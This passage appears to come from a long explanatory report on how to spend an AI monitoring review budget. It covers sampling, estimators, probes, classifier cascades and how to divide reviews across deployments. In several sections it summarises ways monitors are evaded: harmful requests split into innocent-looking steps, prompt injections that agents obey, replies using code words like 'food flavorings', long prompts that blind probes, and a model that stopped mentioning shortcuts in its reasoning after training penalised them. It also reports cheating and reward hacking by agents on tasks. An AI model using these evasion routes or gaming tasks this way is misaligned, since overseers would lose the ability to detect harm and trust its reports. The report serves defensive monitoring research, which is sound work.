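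A language model then labels the sampled posts, using a policy description that experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. The risk score influences which posts enter the sample but is never used as a label. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. In a simulation of severe deterioration, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

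The risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human review. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of about 5 to 6.5% in how common violations are. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check these results directly.

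A sample with more violations doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 increased the share to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 4$, the post scoring 0.8 is about 350,000 times as likely to enter the sample as the one scoring 0.02. Violations with low scores are therefore rarely sampled, but when one is, it dominates the estimate. The 490–10 split in the earlier table has the same problem, since one harmful case among the ten unflagged reviews would add 9,900 to the estimated total.

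*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a method that divides the items into groups and then favours high-scoring items within each group, which can reduce the damage from badly calibrated scores.

#### When the reviewer makes mistakes

When harm is rare, false alarms distort the estimated rate far more than missed cases do. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content will measure a violation rate of about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. A labeller with no false alarms that caught only half the violations would measure 0.05%, half the true rate.

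In the 500-review example, a reviewer who mislabels 1% of harmless interactions as harmful will report two or three false cases among the 250 unflagged reviews. Each counts as 396 cases in the estimate, so together they add about 1,000 false cases when the true total is 299. The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person check every harmful verdict in the unflagged sample, since there will be very few. Similarly, when a measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling and send the violations that contribute most to the estimate to experts before accepting the change.

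A team can also correct the measured rate with arithmetic if it knows how often its labeller errs. With recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

For the labeller above, this is (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), which recovers the true rate of 0.1%. However, $f$ is hard to measure. If it is 0.1%, checking 3,000 harmless items will produce about three false alarms, too few to estimate it precisely.

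Reviewers may also be influenced by what they know about a case. In Farahat's study, a person was more likely to label well-paid jobs as remote when they could see the salary, though the evidence was only suggestive. It would therefore be sensible to hide the monitor's score from reviewers.

### Why the riskiest item may not be the most useful to review

Even a team that only wants to reduce harm should not always start with the highest risk score. Suppose one transcript has a 90% chance of being harmful, but the company has already closed the account. Another has a 40% chance, and its user is still active. If the possible harm is equal, reviewing the second transcript will probably prevent more harm.

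Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, express this idea as a score for AI-generated answers awaiting human review:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

Here $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how easily a reviewer could correct it, $h$ is how serious the error would be, and $q$ is the cost of the review. A wrong number that the reviewer can replace from a table has a $c$ of 1. A claim that goes beyond its evidence has a $c$ of 0.09, because the evidence may show that something is wrong without showing the correct answer.

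The score was tested on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The budget allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked the answers by risk alone, and the other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by estimates of $c$ and $h$.

| Queue | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after review and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
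| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The near-tie in the first column was almost inevitable. There were 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, so even a perfect queue would have left 60% of them unreviewed, and both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. But the risk-only queue had about 43 wrong answers that the benchmark's rules could repair, while the review-value queue had about 102.

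This supports the principle better than the particular numbers. Park and colleagues chose the values of $c$ themselves, and their rules for what counts as repairable depend on the same error types, so the review-value queue had a built-in advantage. When they raised both judgements behind $c$ by 0.2 for every type, the advantage disappeared. The review-value queue also left more of the severity-weighted wrongness unreviewed (67%, compared with 55% for the risk-only queue), and it contained none of the overstretched claims in the run that the study breaks down by error type.

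Half the answers in this test were wrong, which is far from the conditions of AI monitoring. When only 5% were wrong, the queues again tied on the share left unreviewed, at about 16%. The share left after repair was 55% for the review-value queue and 63% for the risk-only queue, a smaller advantage for review value than when half the answers were wrong.

The formula includes only the benefit of repairing the item under review. Unlike the value of information in the previous section, it leaves out what the team might learn about other interactions. For example, a transcript that nobody can repair may still be the first sign of a new kind of failure.

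### Combining the two aims in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used some audits to find underpaid tax and others to estimate how much tax people underpay. For the estimate, it examines about 15,000 tax returns a year, selected randomly at rates that vary by taxpayer group. These audits also reveal new kinds of underpayment and supply the data for the IRS's risk model. The other audits target returns that are likely to need a large correction.

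Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose outcomes they already knew, as the whole population. Each year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and the results became available a year later.

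The paper's own method, adaptive bin sampling, predicts the underpayment on each return and groups the returns by this prediction. It draws more often from the groups with high predicted underpayment but chooses at random within each group. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimated underpayment, and spread is how much the estimate varied between repeated trials.

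| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, strong targeting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
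| Adaptive bin sampling, milder targeting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bin sampling found 5% less money than pure targeting, a difference within the margin of error, and removed nearly all the bias. However, its spread was twice that of a fully random sample.

The strongly targeted version of adaptive bin sampling may be a poor choice for estimating a single year's underpayment. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, is roughly 31%, compared with 19% for pure targeting and 10% for targeting with some random audits. The last two use a model to predict the underpayment on returns that nobody audited, which keeps the spread low. Averaging over several years reduces the spread but not a constant bias, so adaptive bin sampling would become more accurate than pure targeting after about four years if the errors were independent. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive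 bin sampling because government estimates often have to be demonstrably unbiased. An AI company has more freedom, but it would need some random reviews to know how biased its model's estimate was.

Making about a tenth of the tax audits random cut the bias of pure targeting by more than half and reduced the money found by only about 5%. The same random share would probably yield less in AI monitoring, because a random review of AI traffic may find something harmful one time in a thousand, while nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200 of underpaid tax. The replay also couldn't show how taxpayers would respond to a new way of choosing audits.

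### Keeping part of the sample random and unpredictable

In the 500-review example, reviewing a flagged interaction finds 0.2 harmful cases on average, and reviewing an unflagged one finds 0.001. Choosing 50 of the reviews at random from the unflagged group therefore reduces the number of cases found per batch from 100 to about 90. If all 50 are clean, the upper bound on the harmful rate among unflagged interactions is still 6%, which is too high to be reassuring. But if the team does this every week, it will have 2,600 random reviews after a year, and if all were clean, the bound would be about 0.12%. If the monitor began missing more harmful cases and the unflagged rate rose to 1%, the team would probably find a case in its random reviews within a month, while a team that read only flagged interactions might never notice the change.

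Random reviews give the team a baseline to compare its targeted reviews against, as random ocean areas did for ECMWF. They can also catch kinds of harm that the monitor's designers didn't anticipate.

The sample also has to be unpredictable to guard against deliberate misuse. A team that reads every thousandth interaction, or does its random reviews on Monday mornings, knows the inclusion probabilities but leaves a pattern that others can learn. Drawing the sample after the interactions happen is safer. The team can then publish the review rates without revealing which interactions it will read.

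Random review is a weak deterrent against a single harmful request. With 50 reviews among 99,000 unflagged interactions, someone who has learned to stay below the monitor's threshold faces a one in 1,980 chance of review each time. The deterrent is much stronger against a long campaign, because the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of 1,000 requests is about 40%. The reviewer must still recognise the request as harmful, which is difficult if the user has divided the work into steps that look innocent on their own.

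Random review of a consumer chatbot also intrudes on users' privacy, because staff read conversations in which nothing looked suspicious. Critics of random tax audits raise a similar objection, that the audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

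## Choosing between action logs, written reasoning and model internals

After choosing an interaction to examine, a team has to decide whether to check its action log, conversation text, written reasoning, internal activations, or some combination of these. The records differ in how much of the budget they take to check and in the errors they are prone to. They all come from the same task and contain overlapping information, so the value of checking one depends on which others the team has already checked.

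| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent did | Why it did it, and harm done through words alone |
| Conversation text | The request, the reply and any text from tools | Actions the reply leaves out, and meaning hidden in code words |
| Written reasoning | Plans and motives, sometimes before the agent acts | Anything the model doesn't write down |
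| Activations | Signs of whatever a probe's designers trained it to detect | Everything else |

For an agent, the action log is usually the most direct evidence of harm, but a reviewer who has only the log may not be able to tell a mistake from sabotage. The log is also of little use for monitoring a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

A monitor can be misled if it reads only one side of a conversation. Anthropic used to check requests and replies separately for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both checks. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, and others told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. Anthropic then had one classifier read each reply together with its request. People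 paid to attack the new system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is about half the rate, but the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two weaknesses in the new system.

Written reasoning can help a reviewer distinguish a misread instruction from a deliberate shortcut. Its usefulness depends on what the model writes, which training can change.

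Probes need very little compute. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. But a probe produces only a score, so someone still has to read the text to find out what happened.

Activations are also hard to store. The model in that example produces about 188,000 numbers per token, which would take up 377 kilobytes at two bytes each, compared with about four bytes for the text. A company can store transcripts for years, but storing activations on that scale is impractical, so it has to run the model over old conversations again to use a new probe on them.

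### Judging the conversation or the action

The choice of record matters less if the monitor looks for the wrong thing in it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The transcripts cover two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a *prompt injection*, a harmful instruction arrives in an email, web page or other tool output, and the agent may follow it as if the user had written it.

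The benchmark also records whether a monitor raises its first flag in time. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14, agrees to send it to a company's employees at message 25, and mails their stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Only a first flag from message 25 to message 68 counts as timely.

The table shows results for four monitors that all use the same model, Gemma 4 26B. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

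| What the monitor read and judged | Decomposition attacks caught | Caught in time | Injections caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, for the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, for its overall intention | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the whole conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

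The second monitor has no result for injections because it flagged at least 63% of the harmless transcripts at any usable threshold. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains an injected instruction, including those where the agent ignored it. A monitor that judges the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. The third monitor reads the same conversation but judges what the agent does, so it can tell whether the agent followed the instruction.

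Ready-made safety classifiers had a similar problem. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the decomposition attacks in the main set but only 49% of the injections. These classifiers detect categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent obeying someone other than its user.

The low figures for timely detection of decomposition attacks are less bad than they look, because nearly all the untimely flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues checked 21 of them, and 18 were on preparatory steps such as drafting the phishing email. A system that blocks agents automatically would interrupt work before anything harmful had happened, but a team that reviews transcripts afterwards loses little from an early flag. However, the timely detection figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed beforehand,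 Gemma's figures for decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

False alarms may be a bigger concern for a small review budget. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. On most of the models they tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies, mostly because of the earlier steps. The monitor that judged overall intention often treated the refusal as evidence of harm.

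One model wrote nearly all the transcripts and simulated many of the tools. Real attackers can also adapt. Pramod and colleagues cite another benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent tries to avoid detection. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate failed to catch 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in any of ten tries.

### What it costs to reread a conversation

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one transcript:

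$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C} \ell(V_t) \;+\; \kappa_{\text{out}}\,N_s \sum_{t \in C} \ell(o_t)$$

The monitor gives a score at each point in the set $C$. At point $t$, it reads the text $V_t$ and writes the text $o_t$. The length of a text in tokens is $\ell$, and the prices per token read and written are $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$. Each score is the average of $N_s$ answers from the monitor, and $N_s$ was five for most of the models in the benchmark.

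The first sum grows quickly if the monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message. Suppose a conversation has 100 messages of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads from the beginning each time reads 200 tokens, then 400, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 1.01 million. For $n$ messages of equal length, the total is proportional to $n(n+1)/2$, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples it. With 200 messages, the monitor reads 4.02 million tokens.

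Scoring only every tenth message reduces the total for the 100-message conversation to 110,000 tokens, but the monitor may raise a flag up to nine messages late. A company can also store the monitor's computation for text it has already read, so rereading takes much less computation than the formula would give. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to check a reply continuously while the model is writing it.

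Whether rereading the whole conversation is worth the money depends on the monitoring model. The next table compares four sizes of Qwen3.5, each judging the agent's actions from the latest message alone and from the whole conversation. It shows the share of attacks caught, again with at most 10% false alarms.

| Model size (parameters) | Decomposition, latest message | Decomposition, whole conversation | Injection, latest message | Injection, whole conversation |
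|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 69% | 78% | 59% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 73% | 90% | 60% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 70% | 93% | 62% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 84% | 95% | 75% | 99.8% |

Reading more made the smallest model worse at catching injections. For decomposition attacks, the 4-billion-parameter model with the whole conversation did better than the 27-billion-parameter model with one message. If the price per token is proportional to model size, the smaller model is also cheaper for conversations of up to about 12 messages, after which rereading the conversation costs more than the smaller model saves.

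Asking the monitor to reason at length used far more tokens for little or no gain in detection. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma's scores for decomposition attacks rose by 0.013 to 0.036, but it wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its scores fell slightly. By contrast, asking about the agent's latest action instead of the conversation's intention raised Gemma's score for injections from 0.52 to 0.985.

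### Cheap checks first

A company can save a lot by using an expensive monitor only on messages that a cheap one finds suspicious. Suppose it has a million messages to check, and a probe costs 0.001 per message while a model costs 1. Running the model on every message would cost 1,000,000. Running the probe on every message, and the model only on the 1% the probe scores as most suspicious, would cost 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000.

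The saving reduces recall somewhat, because the recall rates of successive stages multiply. If the probe passes on 90% of the harmful messages and the model flags 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect model could not raise it above 90%, because the model receives only the messages the probe passes on.

If 1,000 of the million messages are harmful, the two stages catch 855 of them at a cost of about 13 each. Running the model on everything would catch 950, but each of the extra 95 would cost about 10,400. Lowering the probe's threshold may be better. If passing on 5% of messages raised the probe's recall to 97%, the total cost would be 51,000, and the company would catch about 67 more harmful messages than the current threshold does, at about 600 for each extra one.

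Anthropic's experience shows that the first stage needs to cost very little, because it runs on every exchange. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues used a first classifier that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit each time it runs, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, so the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Replacing the first classifier with a probe nearly eliminates the first stage's cost. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average total from 0.43 to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

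| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The traffic figures for the last system come from a month of running it in the background on real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Part of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third before Anthropic added the probe.

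There is only weak evidence that the last system is also safer. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and they would have found about 1.7 at the previous system's rate. The results suggest that the probe saved a lot of money without making the system much easier to attack. They don't show what was in the 94.5% of traffic that never reached the second stage, and a company can find that out only by reviewing a random sample of it.

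### How probes fail when the inputs change

Probes can nearly match much larger monitors on text similar to their training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The training examples were synthetic, and most of the test conversations were real. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best separate monitoring model caught 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the compute.

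Neither figure is good enough for a monitor working alone. A probe used as a first stage can have more false alarms, but they soon add up. In the million-message example, passing on 30% of messages instead of 1% would raise the total cost from 11,000 to 301,000.

Some of the probe's errors came from single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also rate the stakes too low when a request contained a phrase such as "responsible money laundering", or combined a harmful request with a harmless one about a holiday in Barcelona. McKenzie and colleagues could reduce errors by training the probe further on examples from the setting where it would be used, and as few as 32 examples helped.

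The length of the input can matter even more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the three probes in the table without very long prompts, then tested them on several kinds of attack, including harmful requests buried in large amounts of code. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts.

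| Share of attacks missed | Simple probe | Attention probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long prompts | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that become harmful gradually | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known tricks for bypassing safety training | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

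The attention probe did almost as well as Gemini on short prompts but missed 88% of the attacks on long ones, a failure that a team testing only on short prompts would not have seen. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of words hardly affects the result. The attention probe gives some words more weight, but this wasn't enough to solve the problem. The improved probe calculates a score for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

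Another probe, which kept only the strongest signals, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

No probe or model did best on every kind of input, so Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Gemini. Anthropic's system instead sends all high scores to the second stage. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the combination does little to catch attacks that the probe gives a very low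 score. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

### When training changes the record

A monitor can also become less accurate when its inputs stay the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

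A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. Suppose a monitor reads only the reasoning and recognises every shortcut that the model mentions. Flags would have dropped by 61%, which would have looked like good news to a team that could not see that the monitor's recall had fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

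An instrument can lose accuracy without any visible fault, as happened in 2008 when ECMWF's system mistimed dropsonde readings. ECMWF could correct its procedure, but a company whose model has learned to leave things out of its written reasoning may have no simple way to reverse this.

The same could happen to any record that a company uses to reward or penalise a model during training, including probe scores. Probes also depend on the model whose activations they read, so a probe that worked on the last version needs retesting, and probably retraining, before anyone relies on it for the next.

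A team can detect the problem by finding shortcuts in the action logs, without looking at the reasoning, and then counting how many of them the reasoning mentions. With Google's figures, the reasoning would have mentioned about 44 of 50 shortcuts before the penalty and about 32 of 50 afterwards. That difference is about three standard errors, so 50 confirmed cases from each period would be enough to notice it.

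### Why a second kind of signal can be worth more

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, and the team can afford either a better version that misses 7% or a second monitor that misses 40%. Despite its higher miss rate, adding the second monitor catches more harmful cases if its misses are independent of the first monitor's. Only 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of harmful cases then get past both, so flagging a case when either monitor does gives a recall of 96%, compared with 93% for the better version of the first monitor.

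If the second monitor catches only cases that the first already catches, it adds nothing, like a second dropsonde released into the same air.

The team benefits from independent errors only if both monitors examine the same cases. In the earlier two-stage example, the model checks only what the probe passes on, so overall recall is between 85% and 90% however the two sets of errors overlap. If both monitors checked every message and either could raise a flag, recall would be 95% with complete overlap and 99.5% with independent errors.

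Flagging every case that either monitor flags also combines their false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a small study of GPT-2, found that the best way to combine monitors depended on how common errors were and on the assumed relative costs of misses and false alarms. Averaging the monitors' scores is a compromise, because a strong signal from one can outweigh a weak one from the other.

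Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of monitors on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons information. Averaging the scores of a small classifier and an even smaller one improved results only modestly. Averaging the small classifier's scores with a probe's improved them much more, although the probe used almost no compute. The small classifier's scores were also less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a weak model worked better than using either alone, even when the model did worse than the probe. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which combining three different monitors improved results 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of one.

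Two monitors that read different records can still miss the same harms. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data. If the labelling model misses a kind of harm, a probe trained on its labels may miss it too, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the gap. An action log and a model's written reasoning are probably more independent than two classifiers reading the same text, but a team would need to measure this for its own systems.

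To do so, the team needs harmful cases that it found without using either monitor, for example through random review. Suppose it has 100 such cases, and the probe catches 80 of them while a monitor of the action log catches 60. If their errors are independent, they will both catch about 48 of the same cases, and the log monitor will add about 12 that the probe missed. If they both catch 58 of the same cases, the log monitor will add only two. The team should compare the cost of the log monitor with those 12 or two extra cases, not with the 60 it catches in total.

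## Dividing the budget among deployments and testing the division

Before its reviewers choose any transcripts, a company with several AI deployments has to decide how many reviews each deployment gets. Neyman's rule, which the 500-review example used to divide reviews between flagged and unflagged interactions, also works for deployments. The team only has to factor in how serious a harmful case would be in each deployment and how much a review there costs.

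### The rule with stakes and costs

Suppose that deployment $i$ handles $N_i$ interactions a month, that a share $p_i$ of them are harmful, and that each harmful one does $u_i$ units of harm. If an outcome is 1 for a harmful interaction and 0 for a harmless one, its standard deviation is $S_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. When reviewers read $n_i$ random interactions from each deployment and make no mistakes, the variance of the estimated total harm is

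$$\text{Var} = \sum_i \frac{(N_i\,u_i\,S_i)^2}{n_i}$$

One more review in a deployment lowers its term by roughly $(N_i u_i S_i)^2/n_i^2$. If a dollar buys a larger fall in one deployment than in another, the team should move money there until the two are equal. With a cost of $c_i$ per review, this gives

$$n_i \propto \frac{N_i\,u_i\,S_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

The product $N_iu_i$ measures how sensitive the total harm is to an error in the rate, and $S_i$ measures how unpredictable a single interaction is. The rule therefore uses the same quantities as expected error reduction. If all reviews use the same amount of the budget, greedy selection finds exactly the best division, because each further review of a deployment is worth less than the one before and, by assumption, provides no information about the other deployments.

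### One thousand reviews for three deployments

Take an imaginary company with a consumer chatbot, coding agents for its customers, and research agents that work inside the company.

| Deployment | Interactions a month | Share harmful | Harm per case | Total harm | $N_iu_iS_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Coding agents | 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 99,500 |
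| Research agents | 10,000 | 2% | 100 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

The last column adds up to about 271,100, and chat accounts for 11.7%. With 1,000 reviews of equal cost, chat therefore gets 117, coding agents get 367 and research agents get 516. The estimate of total harm then has a standard error of about 8,600, compared with a true total of 31,000.

| Division of 1,000 reviews | Chat | Coding | Research | Standard error |
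|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's rule | 117 | 367 | 516 | 8,600 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 9,600 |
| By traffic | 901 | 90 | 9 | 47,800 |

The equal split is as accurate as about 800 reviews under Neyman's rule, so a team that knew nothing about its deployments would waste only a fifth of its budget. The split by traffic is as accurate as only about 32 reviews under that rule, yet a team gets roughly this split whenever it pools all its transcripts and samples them uniformly. It gives research agents nine reviews, which find nothing harmful 83% of the time, and the estimate then leaves out two thirds of the harm. Each harmful case they do find adds 111,000 units to the estimate.

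Traffic multiplied by harm per case is one million for all three deployments, so their weights differ only through $S_i$. For rare harms, $S_i$ is close to the square root of the harm rate. Research agents do harm 20 times as often as the chatbot but get only 4.4 times as many reviews. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated rates, so a tenfold error changes a deployment's weight only about threefold.

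A deployment's share of the reviews also falls with the square root of its cost per review. If a research transcript takes four times as long to review as the others, the same budget covers 77 chat reviews, 242 coding reviews and 170 research reviews. Research agents get fewer reviews than before but use 68% of the budget, and the standard error rises to 13,000.

A team that only wanted to find as much harm as possible would use all 1,000 reviews on the research agents. It would find about 20 harmful cases, compared with 14 across all three deployments under Neyman's rule, but would learn nothing about the other two deployments.

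### When the assumed rates are wrong

The rule requires the harm rates, which the team is trying to measure. Suppose the team assumes a rate of 0.1% for the chatbot, but the true rate is 1%. The division chosen by the rule then has a standard error of 12,200, compared with 10,900 for the equal split. The team may also not notice its mistake, because at a rate of 1% there is a 31% chance that all 117 chat reviews find no harm. With the 333 chat reviews of the equal split, that chance is less than 4%.

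A pilot reduces this risk. Suppose the team first reviews 100 random interactions from each deployment and finds no harmful cases in chat, one among the coding agents and two among the research agents. The estimated chat rate is then zero, and the rule would give the chatbot no more reviews. A common remedy is to add one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each sample before calculating the rates. The rule then divides the full 1,000 reviews, including the pilot, into 243 for chat, 341 for the coding agents and 416 for the research agents. The standard error is about 9,000 if the true chat rate is 0.1% and 10,800 if it is 1%, lower than with the equal split in both cases.

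Published rates can't replace the pilot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes 1,518 runs, all audited for cheating, in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% without cheating, so they cheated their way to a pass in about 15% of runs. The paper notes that the US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a benchmark called Cybench. A team that planned with 0.3% when the true figure was 15% would give the deployment less than a sixth of the weight it needed. The two audits may have covered different models and conditions, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often the models cheated, which is another reason for a team to measure its own rate.

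Automated detection also tends to underestimate cheating rates. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but the agency warns that its tool may have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor against cheating found by hand and still treats the monitor's rates as lower bounds. If a monitor misses half the cases, the true rate is double the measured one, and the deployment should get about 1.4 times as much weight.

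#### When some cases are much worse than others

The example assumes that every harmful case in a deployment does the same amount of harm, but real incidents vary in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents have reported. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures.

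Suppose these four grades correspond to 0, 1, 10 and 100 units of harm. The average incident does about 5.5 units, and severe incidents account for 62% of the total harm. A team that assigned the average harm to every incident would underestimate the spread by a factor of 3.4, and would need about twelve times as many reviews as planned to reach the same accuracy. $S_i$ should therefore measure the spread of the harm itself, which gives more weight to deployments where a single case could be disastrous.

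### Counting the reviews that already exist

A monitoring team should take account of its old reviews, just as flight planners allow for routine observations. Suppose it already has correct labels for 5,000 randomly chosen coding transcripts. Another coding review would then reduce the variance by little more than 1% as much as another research review would, so the coding agents should get no new reviews. The team should instead give 184 of its 1,000 reviews to chat and 816 to research agents. This lowers the standard error to 5,600, compared with about 7,000 under the original division of 117 for chat, 367 for coding and 516 for research.

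Labels become less useful when the system changes. If engineers have replaced the model since those labels were made, the team might count 5,000 old labels as only 500 new ones. The best division is then 175 new reviews for chat, 50 for coding agents and 775 for research agents. Labels for transcripts that a monitor flagged are much less useful for this purpose, because they don't show how often the monitor misses harm.

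The team may also learn less from its reviews than their number suggests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads between agents that can see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Ten transcripts from one group of agents may therefore show the same cheat ten times.

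If reviewers take $m$ transcripts from each team of agents and the outcomes within a team have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

With ten transcripts per team and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 516 research reviews give only as much information as about 140 independent ones. Taking one transcript from each team avoids this loss. Once reviewers find a cheat, they should also check the agents that saw it, because in Vaid's experiments a cheat still spread after a reviewer had rejected it. But they must leave these follow-up reviews out of the estimated rate, because including them would make it far too high.

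### Where the stakes are high and the evidence is thin

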